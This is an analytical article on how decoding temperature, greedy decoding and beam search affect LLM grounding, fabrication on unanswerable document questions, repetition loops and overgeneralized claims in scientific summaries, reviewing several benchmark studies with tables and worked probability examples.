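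The same thing can happen with just two openings. Suppose an answer about the pet deposit begins with either "The deposit is", with probability 0.6, or "The lease", with probability 0.4. After "The deposit is", the most probable continuation is "€300", at 0.5, and other amounts share the remaining 0.5. After "The lease", the continuation "does not mention one" has probability 0.9, and an invented amount has 0.1. The full answer "The deposit is €300" therefore has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, while "The lease does not mention one" has 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The supported answer is the most probable overall, but greedy decoding doesn't produce it because it selects the more probable opening without taking the continuations into account.

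In this example the model gives the supported answer 0% of the time at temperature zero, 30% at T = 0.5, 36% at T = 1 and 34% at T = 2. A little randomness helps the model choose the better opening, but too much causes errors in the continuation. A sweep dominated by this mechanism would therefore show the best grounding at a moderate temperature, and no effect on single-token answers, because they have no continuation.

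An obvious remedy is to look for the most probable answer as a whole. Holtzman and colleagues explain that finding it exactly is not feasible because there are too many possible texts. Beam search is the usual approximation.

The most probable text is not always good. When Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, continue a story, beam search with 32 partial continuations repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. With 64 or more, the highest-scoring continuation was empty. They note that researchers have reported similar problems in translation, a task with a source, when the search is very wide. This may partly explain why beam search did slightly worse than greedy decoding with the small Qwen model on chart questions. If greedy decoding's failure to look ahead were the main cause of unsupported text, a modest beam search should beat it.

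### Greedy text can loop

A model's own output becomes part of its input, so any repetition makes further repetition more likely. Holtzman and colleagues found with GPT-2 that the probability of a phrase rose with each repetition. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, whatever their length, including phrases drawn at random. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" in the input raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1.

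*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) attributes the effect to a shortcut that models learn in training, copying from recent text. Copying helps a model quote a source, but the model can copy its own last line just as easily.

Greedy decoding is especially prone to repetition. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that repetition reinforces itself more strongly for sentences that were more probable initially, and greedy decoding tends to write such sentences. It also cannot choose a different token to stop the repetition once the repeated token is the most probable one.

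Suppose a model is extracting a list of furniture from a lease and has begun to repeat a line. For simplicity, treat each repeat as a single choice with a probability of 0.9 at T = 1. The chance of 20 more repeats is then 12% at T = 1, 78% at T = 0.5 and 100% at temperature zero. If the repetition has already raised the probability to 0.999, the chance is 98% even at T = 1, so randomness helps the model escape a loop mainly near its start.

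Repetition explains why loops continue, but not why they begin. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, studied how they begin in reasoning models, which often loop at low temperatures. They trained a small model to walk through a network where a starting point leads to a hub with five paths out, one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples, each step went towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3.

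The model could not learn which of the five paths was right. A learner in that position divides the 0.7 equally among them, giving each 0.14, so returning to the start is the most probable single step. Greedy decoding therefore tended to go back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, whereas picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. Something similar may happen when the next step of a problem is hard for a reasoning model and it restates an earlier fact instead.

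The training examples in a second version of the task showed paths being tried at random until one reached the goal, so there was nothing hard to learn. But the trained model gave certain paths slightly higher probabilities, and these were mostly the same paths on each visit to the hub. Greedy decoding therefore kept repeating them and reached the goal 44% of the time, compared with about 99% at the nonzero temperatures the researchers tried.

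The researchers also found that when they made one training example in 1,000 a pure loop, the probability of returning to the start of the loop rose towards 1 the longer the loop lasted. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant. Ordinary training data contain some repetitive text, so real models may learn this behaviour in the same way.

Pipis and colleagues call raising the temperature a stopgap, because it reduces looping without correcting what the model failed to learn. In a variant of the first task whose training examples sometimes included wrong paths, the model took 67 steps on average at T = 1, while a perfect learner would have needed 25.

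The effect also occurs in speech models. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) examines systems that can listen and speak at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it had not come up, and the more often they inserted it, the more often the systems said it over the next 20 seconds.

A loop can repeat a sentence that the source supports, so it is not always unsupported content in the strict sense. But it may use up the length limit before the model reaches the answer, and in data extraction every duplicated row is an entry that the source does not contain. Holtzman and colleagues consider repetition less of a problem when the output is tied to a source, and short answers are less likely to contain it.

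If repetition loops caused most of the failures in a test, the failures would be concentrated at temperature zero and just above it, mostly in long outputs, and would become less common as the temperature rose. Grading answers only as right or wrong would not distinguish these failures from invented facts, but checking output lengths would help, because many of the failed outputs would end exactly at the length limit.

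## Experiments on question answering and data extraction from documents

In March 2026, Roig published a large study of how temperature affects models' answers to questions about documents. It covered 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with between 1 billion and 480 billion parameters. Each model answered the questions eight times at each of four temperatures: 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. All 35 models received about 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 also received 128,000, and 11 received 200,000. In total, the models processed 172 billion tokens.

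### Leases, sales reports and staff evaluations

Roig again generated the documents from a database that serves as the answer key. They are leases, sales agents' reports and staff evaluations. The shortest set in Roig's earlier study had 10 leases, 44 sales reports and 56 evaluations. The same invented people appear throughout, so some questions require a model to combine information from several documents. For example, an agent who closes a lease may also write a sales report and receive an evaluation.

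| Type of question | Example | Roig's name for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in a single document | The monthly rent in a particular lease | Grounding |
| Answer spread over several documents | The number of leases a landlord has | Aggregation |
| No answer in the documents | The rent paid by a tenant who does not exist | Fabrication (the error rate) |

A model can score well on grounding, which covers only questions about facts in the documents, and still invent answers when the documents contain none. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same grounding score at their best settings, 91.5% and 90.2%. But GLM 4.5 Air fabricated answers to 3.4% of the unanswerable questions and Llama 3.1 70B to 49.5%, a difference that a test with only answerable questions would not show.

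### Which temperature won

Roig counted how often temperature zero gave the best average score in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware.

| Score | T = 0 best | A higher temperature best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 | 36 |
| Aggregation | 51 | 39 |
| Grounding (single-document accuracy) | 42 | 48 |
| Fabrication | 42 | 48 |

Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, but the table compares temperature zero with the best of three other settings. If temperature had no effect, each of the four settings would win 22 or 23 times by chance. On fabrication, temperature zero won 42 times and the other three settings shared the remaining 48 wins. Temperature zero therefore won more often than any other single setting, unless one of them won at least 42 times. On overall accuracy, no other setting can have won more than 36 times.

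Temperature zero was best in 42 combinations, but it may not lower fabrication on average. If raising the temperature steadily increased fabrication in half of the combinations and steadily decreased it in the other half, temperature zero would be best in 45 of them.

A similar pattern can appear without a steady trend. When a model is almost undecided, as in the pet deposit example, eight greedy runs mostly repeat one choice, while sampling produces a mixture. The greedy average is therefore more likely to be the best or worst of the four averages than to fall in between. So we would expect roughly 42 wins if a higher temperature increased fabrication about as often as it reduced it.

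The case for temperature zero is a little stronger on overall accuracy. Ninety tosses of a fair coin would give 54 or more heads only about 4% of the time. But the 90 combinations are not independent, because they come from just 35 models, which Roig tested at up to three lengths and on up to three kinds of hardware. A model that does best at zero with one set of documents probably tends to do so with another.

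On AMD hardware, DeepSeek V3.1 had the same fabrication rate, 14.38%, at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. Roig suspects a quirk of the serving software. Which setting counts as best in such a case depends on how ties are scored.

A fairer test would compare temperature zero with one alternative chosen in advance, such as 0.4, for every model. Roig promises to release the raw results, which would make this comparison possible.

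### How much the temperature changed

Counting wins treats a difference of 0.1 points the same as one of 10 points. The median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 points at 32,000 tokens, and most gaps were below 2 points at 200,000 tokens. The best and worst models differed by more than 72 points, with 97.4% for GLM 4.5 and 24.8% for Llama 3.2 1B.

Some gaps were much larger, and model size did not reliably predict them. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the smallest models, fell from 42.7% at its best setting to about 34% at T = 1, which fits the theory that weaker models benefit more from less randomness. But Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest, had a gap of 7.9 points. Questions that draw on several documents were the most sensitive to temperature, with gaps of up to 11.9 points.

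The 2-point median is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst temperature settings. Roig later describes it as temperature zero's accuracy advantage, but in 40% of combinations the best setting was not zero. Even with the temperature fixed at zero, moving from Nvidia to AMD hardware changed accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 points in seven models. For the six of these where Roig also reports the gap between temperatures, that gap ranged from 1.3 to 3.6 points. By chance alone, the range of four measurements is on average about 1.8 times the difference between two, so noise probably explains some of the gap between temperatures but not all of it.

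The published tables allow a rough estimate of the effect on fabrication. One table gives each model's fabrication rate at the temperature with the best overall accuracy, and another gives its lowest rate at any temperature. At 32,000 tokens, the median difference is 0.2 percentage points. Nearly all of the rates are consistent with asking 126 questions eight times each, so 0.2 points is about two answers in a thousand. The difference is 0.7 points or less for 28 of the 35 models, including 14 for which it is zero. The largest is 3.5 points, for Llama 3.1 70B. A user who picks the most accurate temperature therefore usually gets a fabrication rate close to the model's lowest.

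For seven models, Roig also reports the fabrication rate at temperature zero directly, on two kinds of hardware.

| Model | T = 0, Nvidia | T = 0, AMD | Lowest at any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 5.7% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| GLM 4.6 | 8.7% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 14.9% | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22.8% | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 235B (FP8) | 25.3% | 24.3% | 23.3% |
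| DeepSeek V3 | 28.9% | 28.6% | 26.5% |

GLM 4.5 Air and GLM 4.6 had their lowest rates at temperature zero. For the other five models, the lowest rate was 0.4 to 2.1 points below the better of the two results at zero. These gaps overstate the benefit of a higher temperature, because the last column shows the lowest of many measurements, some of which are low by chance. Results on the two kinds of hardware differed by up to 2.6 points at the same temperature, which Roig regards as ordinary variation between runs.

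The direction of the effect also varies between closely related models. DeepSeek V3 did best at a higher temperature, but its successor, DeepSeek V3.1, got worse as the temperature rose, from 6.4% at zero to 8.4% at T = 1 on Nvidia hardware. We would expect this if each model has its own set of questions on which it is almost equally likely to invent an answer or abstain.

The choice of questions can matter more than the temperature. In Roig's earlier study, which used a temperature of 0.4 throughout, Qwen3 Next 80B fabricated answers to 40.9% of the unanswerable questions at 32,000 tokens. In the March study, its rate was 7.0% at its most accurate setting. The earlier figure comes from only about 11 questions, so four or five difficult ones could produce it. A dozen such questions are therefore too few for a developer to learn much from comparing two temperatures.

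Some newer models also fabricate far less often. With 200,000 tokens of documents, all 11 models in the March study fabricated at least 10% of the time. Three months later, Lewis (2026) reported in *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER* that, on the same benchmark and at the same length, GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned on answered 99.3% of these questions correctly, and Qwen3.5-397B with reasoning answered 99.7%. Lewis did not compare temperatures, but a better temperature could raise these scores by at most 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points.

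Reasoning made a much larger difference than temperature in Roig's tests. At 32,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 got 15.9% of the unanswerable questions wrong without reasoning and 1.6% with it. But the error rate of Qwen3.6-27B rose with reasoning, from 14.4% to 28.4%.

### Loops in long documents

Temperature had a clearer effect on generation loops. Roig counted responses that reached the maximum length, assuming that a model still writing at that point is stuck in a loop. The table gives the share of such responses for six of the ten models Roig lists as most affected.

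| Model | Tokens of documents | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 200,000 | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 200,000 | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.6 | 200,000 | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32,000 | 3.23% | 1.65% | 1.18% | 0.20% |
| GLM 4.7 | 200,000 | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

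For GLM 4.7, loops were about 48 times as frequent at temperature zero as at T = 1, the largest ratio in the study. The absolute difference was 2.5 points, compared with 12 points for Llama 3.1 8B. In eight of the ten models, loops became less frequent with each increase in temperature from 0 to 1. This pattern is hard to attribute to chance, and it fits the earlier explanation of why greedy decoding gets stuck.

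The loops were much more common with longer sources. At 32,000 tokens, most models looped rarely or never at any temperature. At temperature zero, GLM 4.7 looped in 0.29% of responses with 128,000 tokens of documents and in 2.59% with 200,000. Roig's explanation is that long contexts give repetitive patterns more opportunities to form. Most of the questions call for a short answer, such as a name or an amount, so loops can occur even in tasks that don't need a long output.

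Roig calculates that even a rate of 0.29% would cause about 640 failed answers a month if 1,000 users each asked 10 questions every working day.

These loops may also distort the fabrication counts. Roig defines fabrication as the error rate on questions without an answer, so a response that ends mid-loop probably counts as a fabrication even if it contains no invented fact. That would make temperature zero look worse on long documents for a reason unrelated to guessing. At 32,000 tokens this effect should be negligible for most models.

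Roig recommends a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise, but 0.4 does little about loops in some models. In the eight models whose loops declined steadily as temperature rose, moving from 0 to 0.4 removed between 7% and 59% of them. With documents of around 32,000 tokens, most models loop too rarely to justify raising the temperature. With much longer documents, a developer could check how many responses reach the length limit before deciding.

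Roig notes that the study uses a single testing method and only English documents, includes no proprietary models such as GPT or Claude, and tests no temperatures between 0 and 0.4, a range that many developers use. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, and the analyst firm Signal65 supplied the computers. Signal65 employs Lewis and works with Kamiwaza on benchmarks. Neither company has an obvious interest in which temperature performs best. The bigger concern is that nobody has yet repeated the experiment with another method or with real documents.

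### Extracting one number from an abstract

An older experiment used real documents and a wider range of temperatures. In *The Impact of Temperature on Extracting Information From Clinical Trial Publications*, Windisch, Dennstädt and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the abstracts of 996 randomised clinical trials and asked how many people were randomised in each. They tested nine temperatures from 0 to 2, cut off every answer after 10 tokens, and compared the results with numbers that two physicians had collected.

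The reported accuracy covers only answers that contained a usable number. The last two columns show the accuracy over all abstracts, which is the reported accuracy multiplied by the share of usable answers. An answer counts as correct here if it is within 1% of the physicians' number.

| Temperature | GPT-4o: usable answers | GPT-4o: correct among usable | GPT-4o: correct among all | GPT-4o mini: correct among all |
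|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 94.1% | 92.9% | 91.9% |
| 0.5 | 98.7% | 94.3% | 93.1% | 92.2% |
| 1 | 98.8% | 93.7% | 92.6% | 92.1% |
| 1.5 | 98.7% | 93.4% | 92.2% | 92.0% |
| 1.75 | 95.6% | 94.2% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| 2 | 89.2% | 95.3% | 85.0% | 83.8% |

Accuracy hardly changed between temperatures 0 and 1.5, and neither model did best at 0. Above 1.5, accuracy fell because more answers turned into nonsense. Some began with a plausible number, such as 849, and continued with fragments of words in several languages. We would expect this failure because a high temperature makes thousands of improbable tokens more likely to be chosen.

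Scoring only the usable answers can be misleading, as the third column shows. By that measure GPT-4o was most accurate at T = 2, although its accuracy over all abstracts had dropped by about 8 points. Windisch and colleagues suggest that abstracts which do not state the number directly were more likely to produce nonsense. If so, scoring only the usable answers excluded the hardest cases.

An average can also hide rare but serious errors. At T = 1.5, GPT-4o's mean error rose from 1.7% to 3.8%, even though the share of answers within 10% of the right number fell by only 0.7 points. A single answer about 22 times too large would be enough to cause this. For someone extracting invoice amounts, one such error could matter more than a dozen small ones.

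The flat results up to T = 1.5 make sense if the models gave most answers a probability close to 1. If only one other token is possible, a token with a probability of 0.999 at T = 1 still has a probability of about 0.99 at T = 1.5. The answers were also only a few tokens long, which left few chances for error. The same models sorted 900 abstracts by whether they reported a randomised trial, another task with a short answer. GPT-4o was right 95.7% of the time at temperature zero and 96.0% at T = 1.

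The experiment provides little evidence about fabrication. The instructions told the models to return "null" if the abstract gave no information, but the researchers counted "null" as an unusable answer, so a model got no credit for abstaining. Where an abstract was unclear, the physicians looked up the number in the full article, which the models did not have. Some answers marked wrong may therefore have matched the abstract as closely as possible.

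In the test by Windisch and colleagues, nonsense was easy to spot because it broke the format. They also raise the possibility that if software forces a model to answer in a fixed format, such as digits only, a high temperature might instead produce a well-formed but wrong number, which is harder to notice.

### Longer answers

Most answers in these experiments were a name, a number or a short list. Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested longer answers. They gave 400 questions from each of two medical datasets, together with the relevant text, to four older models with about 7 billion parameters each. PubMedQA is based on research articles, and MesaQA on health information for consumers.

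To score an answer, the researchers convert it, the source text and a reference answer into simple statements consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "aspirin, reduces, fever". They compare how the statements connect and what they mean, and combine the two comparisons into a similarity score between 0 and 1. The table gives the average similarity between the models' answers and the source.

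| Dataset | Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MesaQA | Llama-2-7B | 0.724 | 0.721 | 0.725 | 0.703 |
| MesaQA | Gemma-7B | 0.703 | 0.722 | 0.705 | 0.701 |
| MesaQA | Mistral-7B | 0.736 | 0.759 | 0.729 | 0.722 |
| MesaQA | Falcon-7B | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.612 | 0.520 |
| PubMedQA | Llama-2-7B | 0.657 | 0.656 | 0.659 | 0.647 |
| PubMedQA | Gemma-7B | 0.640 | 0.654 | 0.643 | 0.632 |
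| PubMedQA | Mistral-7B | 0.733 | 0.735 | 0.731 | 0.700 |
| PubMedQA | Falcon-7B | 0.556 | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.457 |

Most scores stay within 0.01 to 0.02 of each other, and Arumugam and colleagues describe most models as stable. But T = 1 has the lowest score in all eight rows, which would be very unlikely if temperature made no difference. T = 0.3 has the highest score in five rows, though some of the margins are tiny, and T = 0 has the highest in only one. These results support avoiding T = 1 with such models, but not lowering the temperature all the way to zero.

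Unlike the other models, which were generally stable, Falcon-7B got worse on MesaQA as temperature rose, with its similarity to the reference answers falling from 0.60 at T = 0 to 0.47 at T = 1. It was the weakest model on both datasets, and the researchers included it as a baseline beside three models trained to follow instructions. Its decline fits the earlier finding that weak models and those without instruction training decline most as sampling becomes more random.

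Scores of this kind can miss the errors that matter for grounding. Before comparing two sets of statements, the method treats labels as identical if their meanings are close enough, so it might not distinguish a dose of 50 mg from one of 500 mg, or the year 2018 from 2019. One invented sentence in a long, otherwise accurate answer also changes the average only slightly.

The similarity scores are hard to interpret. In the researchers' own example, two sentences that name different winners of the same tennis final receive a similarity of 0.48, about the same as Falcon's average at T = 1. The score therefore doesn't measure the share of claims that the source supports, and a model could add a false detail to one answer in ten without visibly changing the table.

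In other experiments with longer answers, low temperatures were also safer, but zero was not always best. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a small language model used retrieved records to write about the components of two neural networks. Most measures of quality varied by less than 5% across temperatures, and factual accuracy was highest at 0.3 for both networks. Retrieval precision was 0.468 at every temperature, so fewer than half of the 20 retrieved records were relevant. Temperature cannot improve this because retrieval happens before the model writes anything.

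Temperature had a more consistent effect in *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025), in which Llama-3.1-8B wrote descriptions of molecules. Hallucination scores rose as the temperature went from 0.1 to 0.9. The theory predicts a large effect here because a small model makes many uncertain choices when it writes a free-form description. But the task differs from document question answering because the model has to supply much of the chemistry from memory.

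### Recent models and retrieved passages

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four recent models, including Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-31B, on 1,094 questions at T = 0 and T = 1, keeping everything else the same. The share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 points, and the change was not statistically significant for any model. The models answered from memory, without a source, so this is only indirect evidence about grounding. It does suggest that recent models are much less sensitive to temperature between 0 and 1 than the small Llama models in earlier tests.

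When retrieved passages contradict what a model learned in training, random sampling may bring its answers closer to the passages. As described earlier, six systems tested by Zhou and colleagues adopted altered facts from passages slightly more often at T = 0.7 than in the main greedy runs. The researchers also ran these systems with greedy decoding and an output limit of 256 tokens, which allows a second comparison. The sampling runs used a top-p of 0.9, and the prompt in all the runs below told the models to trust the documents.

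| System | Gave the passage's answer, greedy | Gave the passage's answer, T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 18.6% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.3% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.4% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.8% | 41.3% |
| REDSearcher | 42.7% | 45.9% |
| Search-R1 | 48.1% | 51.2% |

All six systems gave the passage's answer more often with sampling, by 2.6 to 4.5 points. Random errors are unlikely to explain the increase, because an answer counted only if it matched the specific false fact in the passage.

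This comparison does not isolate temperature either. The greedy runs may have allowed longer answers, which give a model more room to mention both facts, and answers that mentioned both did not count. The false facts were also deliberate, so a better-grounded answer was less factual.

The prompt had a larger effect than the generation method. When Zhou and colleagues told models they could let their own knowledge override the documents, the share of answers that followed the passage fell by 11 to 13.5 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset. If a system's answers don't follow its documents, rewriting the instruction on how to use them will probably help more than changing the temperature.

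## Experiments on summarization

The strongest result in favour of temperature zero comes from summaries of scientific papers. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and checked whether the summaries made broad claims that the original texts did not. At temperature zero, the odds that a summary contained a broad claim were 76% lower than at T = 0.7.

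Writing a summary involves many more word choices than giving a date or an amount, so we expect temperature to matter more for summaries than in most of the experiments on document questions. But several features of the study make the size of the effect uncertain.

### Claims that are broader than the source

The researchers looked for three kinds of broad claim. The examples below are invented and based on a trial report stating that 62% of patients who took a drug slept better.

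| Kind of claim | What changes | Example in a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The quantity disappears, and the claim covers a whole category | "The drug helps people with insomnia sleep." |
| Present tense | A result from one group of patients becomes a general fact | "62% of patients who take the drug sleep better." |
| Action-guiding | A finding becomes a recommendation | "Doctors should prescribe the drug for insomnia." |

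One abstract concluded that weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option", although the conclusion did not mention safety.

The sources were 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, such as *The Lancet* and *Nature*, and 100 full medical articles. Two experts labelled each source and summary as generalized if it contained at least one broad claim. A third researcher relabelled 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models. Agreement between the labels ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

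Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a blog post about the study, points out that the method detects broader wording whether or not the evidence justifies it. Scientists often generalize this way when they discuss their own results. This objection has less force for grounding than for factuality, because a summary that claims more than its source is unsupported even if the claim is true. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, warn that broad wording can mislead because laypeople, scientists and language models interpret it differently.

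Still, many of these changes are mild. Readers could disagree about whether replacing "was associated" with "is associated" departs from the source, so the change would be "questionable" in FaithBench's terms. A setting that reduces such changes may not reduce invented names or numbers.

### How strong the temperature result is

Only 400 of the 4,300 summaries of abstracts used temperature zero, and none of the 600 summaries of full articles did. The rest used a temperature of 0.7 or came from chat websites, where users cannot set the temperature.

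The 76% figure comes from a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome. The coefficient for T = 0 compared with T = 0.7 was −1.432, with a standard error of 0.373. Since exp(−1.432) is 0.24, the odds were 76% lower at T = 0, with a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 88%.

Peters and Chin-Yee report that the odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at temperature zero. They describe such claims as "76% less likely", which overstates the effect if read as a drop in probability. If a summary has a 60% chance of containing a broad claim at T = 0.7, the odds are 1.5. Multiplying those odds by 0.24 gives 0.36, which corresponds to a chance of 26%. Reducing the 60% itself by 76% would give 14%.

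The overall rate would fall by less, because the regression gives each abstract its own baseline. Suppose the chance of a broad claim at T = 0.7 is 30% for half the abstracts and 90% for the other half, an average of 60%. Reducing the odds by 76% in each half lowers those chances to 9% and 68%, and the average to 39%.

A bigger problem is that different mixes of models may have written the summaries at the two temperatures. The table gives the share of texts that make broad claims, both for the 100 medical abstracts and for their summaries, which the models all wrote at T = 0.7 with the same simple prompt.

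| Text | Share with a broad claim |
|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% |
| Claude 2 | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% |

The odds of a broad claim are 94% lower for GPT-3.5 Turbo than for Llama 3.3 at the same temperature. If the models that ran at temperature zero were already less prone to broad claims than the rest, temperature would appear to have an effect even if it had none. The paper's tables break down the results by model at T = 0.7 but not at T = 0, so readers cannot use them to compare the same model at both settings.

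One of the paper's analyses combines all ten models, so it cannot correct for this. Another separates the models and allows temperature to affect each one differently. Temperature still had a statistically significant effect in that analysis, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.015). If temperature had no effect, differences at least this large would occur by chance 1.5% of the time. Because the researchers ran several analyses, they required a p-value below 0.025 instead of the usual 0.05. The test also included the unknown settings of the chat websites, so it did not compare only T = 0 with T = 0.7.

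The regressions include the 200 original abstracts, which have no temperature because people wrote them. Including them should not distort the comparison in the combined analysis if the researchers treated all the abstracts alike. A separate term accounts for the difference between abstracts and summaries, so the temperature coefficient depends on the summaries.

The regression also counts broad claims whether or not the source contains them. Of the 200 original abstracts, 54% contained at least one, compared with 70.5% of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries with the simple prompt at T = 0.7. The model introduced broad claims in 41 summaries whose abstracts had none and dropped them from 8 whose abstracts had some. A lower rate at temperature zero could therefore come from adding fewer broad claims or dropping more of them. GPT-4 Turbo's overall odds of including a broad claim would need to fall by only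 51% to match the abstracts. If they fell further, some summaries would be narrower than their sources, which is also unfaithful, though usually less harmful.

Results varied when the researchers had ChatGPT-4 summarize the same 100 articles three times through its website. The odds of a broad claim were 4.8 times as high in the summaries as in the original articles in the first test, 4.5 times in the second and 9.0 times in the third. Chance or changes to the website could explain the doubling between the last two tests. The estimated effect of temperature is larger than that doubling, at about fourfold, but this much variation makes a small unmatched comparison risky.

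The wording of the prompt also mattered. Unexpectedly, the odds of a broad claim rose by 90% when the researchers told models not to introduce any inaccuracies. On the medical abstracts, the rate of broad claims rose from 46% to 87% for DeepSeek and from 65% to 80% for ChatGPT-4o, but fell from 31% to 24% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one, but they did not test this. The differences between models are another reason not to assume that the average effect of a prompt or of temperature applies to every model.

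These results probably show that less randomness reduced broad claims in at least some of the models. A better test would have the same models summarize the same abstracts with the same prompt at both temperatures, and count only the claims that go beyond the abstract. The researchers have published their data, so others could check how closely the existing summaries can be matched.

The effect may also be smaller in current models. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on the paper itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably find the same kinds of broad claim. A single article is weak evidence, but if a model rarely broadens claims, lowering its temperature can do little to reduce that error.

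### Why temperature would affect a bias

Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that models learn from human writing to overgeneralize, and that training for helpfulness may make this worse by rewarding confident answers. This bias seems to be a model error, which greedy decoding would preserve. Lowering the temperature can still reduce it if the model usually gives the narrower wording a higher probability but sometimes samples the broader one.

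Suppose a summary contains five verbs, each of which could be in the past tense, as in the source, or in the present. If the past tense has a probability of 0.8 for each verb at T = 0.7 and the choices are independent, the chance of at least one present-tense verb is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Greedy decoding would reduce that chance to zero by putting all five verbs in the past tense. If the past tense instead has a probability of 0.4, the chance is 99% with sampling and 100% with greedy decoding.

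The researchers counted a summary as generalized if it contained even one broad claim, so their labelling method is sensitive to occasional slips. Even Llama 3.3's rate of 89% does not prove that the model is more likely to use broad wording than narrow wording. If it made five independent choices of tense per summary, each with a 64% probability of the past tense, 89% of its summaries would still contain at least one broad claim. Greedy decoding would then choose the past tense every time and eliminate the broad claims. In practice the choices are not independent, since a model that has written one sentence in the past tense is more likely to continue in it.

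Temperature zero could therefore help one model considerably and make another slightly worse, even if both make broad claims at the same rate at T = 0.7. A developer can check the effect on a particular model by generating summaries of a few dozen documents at both settings and comparing the two summaries of each document.

### Greedy decoding, sampling and beam search on news articles

An earlier experiment is a cleaner comparison, although it varied top-p instead of temperature. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared greedy decoding, top-p sampling and beam search using the same model and news articles.

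Beam search starts with the k most probable first tokens and extends each with every possible next token. It then multiplies the token probabilities within each partial text, keeps the k most probable texts, and repeats this until the texts are complete. With k = 1, it is the same as greedy decoding.

In the earlier pet deposit example, greedy decoding picked the wrong opening. Beam search with k = 2 would keep both openings and return the supported answer, "The lease does not mention one", because it is more probable as a whole.

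The experiment used two collections of news articles, CNN/DM and XSum, each with more than 11,000 test articles. Each XSum summary is a single sentence, while CNN/DM's are longer and closer to the wording of the article. The main model was BART, which has 406 million parameters and had been trained separately on each collection.

Wan and colleagues scored the summaries with several automatic measures. One, DAE, marks a summary sentence as wrong if the article does not support one of the grammatical relations between the sentence's words, such as who did what. People also rated summaries of 200 articles from each collection, with three ratings per summary.

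| Method | CNN/DM: error rate by DAE | CNN/DM: no errors found by people | XSum: error rate by DAE | XSum: no errors found by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, top-p 0.9 | 21.6% | 81.5% | 76.2% | 32.0% |
| Greedy decoding | 8.2% | 92.5% | 65.4% | 45.0% |
| Beam search, k = 10 | 3.3% | 98.0% | 63.5% | 43.5% |

Human raters found that the share of error-free summaries was 11 percentage points higher with greedy decoding than with sampling on CNN/DM, and 13 points higher on XSum. With 200 summaries per method, chance would rarely produce gaps this large. Sampling also came last on both collections in a separate rating of how well summaries captured an article's main points.

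Beam search improved on greedy decoding by 5.5 points on CNN/DM, which suggests that some of the greedy errors there came from choosing each token without looking ahead. On XSum, the raters found beam search 1.5 points worse, a difference of only three summaries.

Errors also increased steadily as top-p sampling included more tokens. The table gives the DAE error rate on CNN/DM for BART and for PEGASUS, a 568-million-parameter model designed for summarization.

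| Model | Greedy | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.4% | 10.1% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| PEGASUS | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15.7% | 17.3% | 21.0% | 28.5% |

For both models, more than half of the total increase came between p = 0.7 and p = 0.9, where sampling begins to include less probable tokens. A small amount of randomness, with p below 0.3, did almost no harm.

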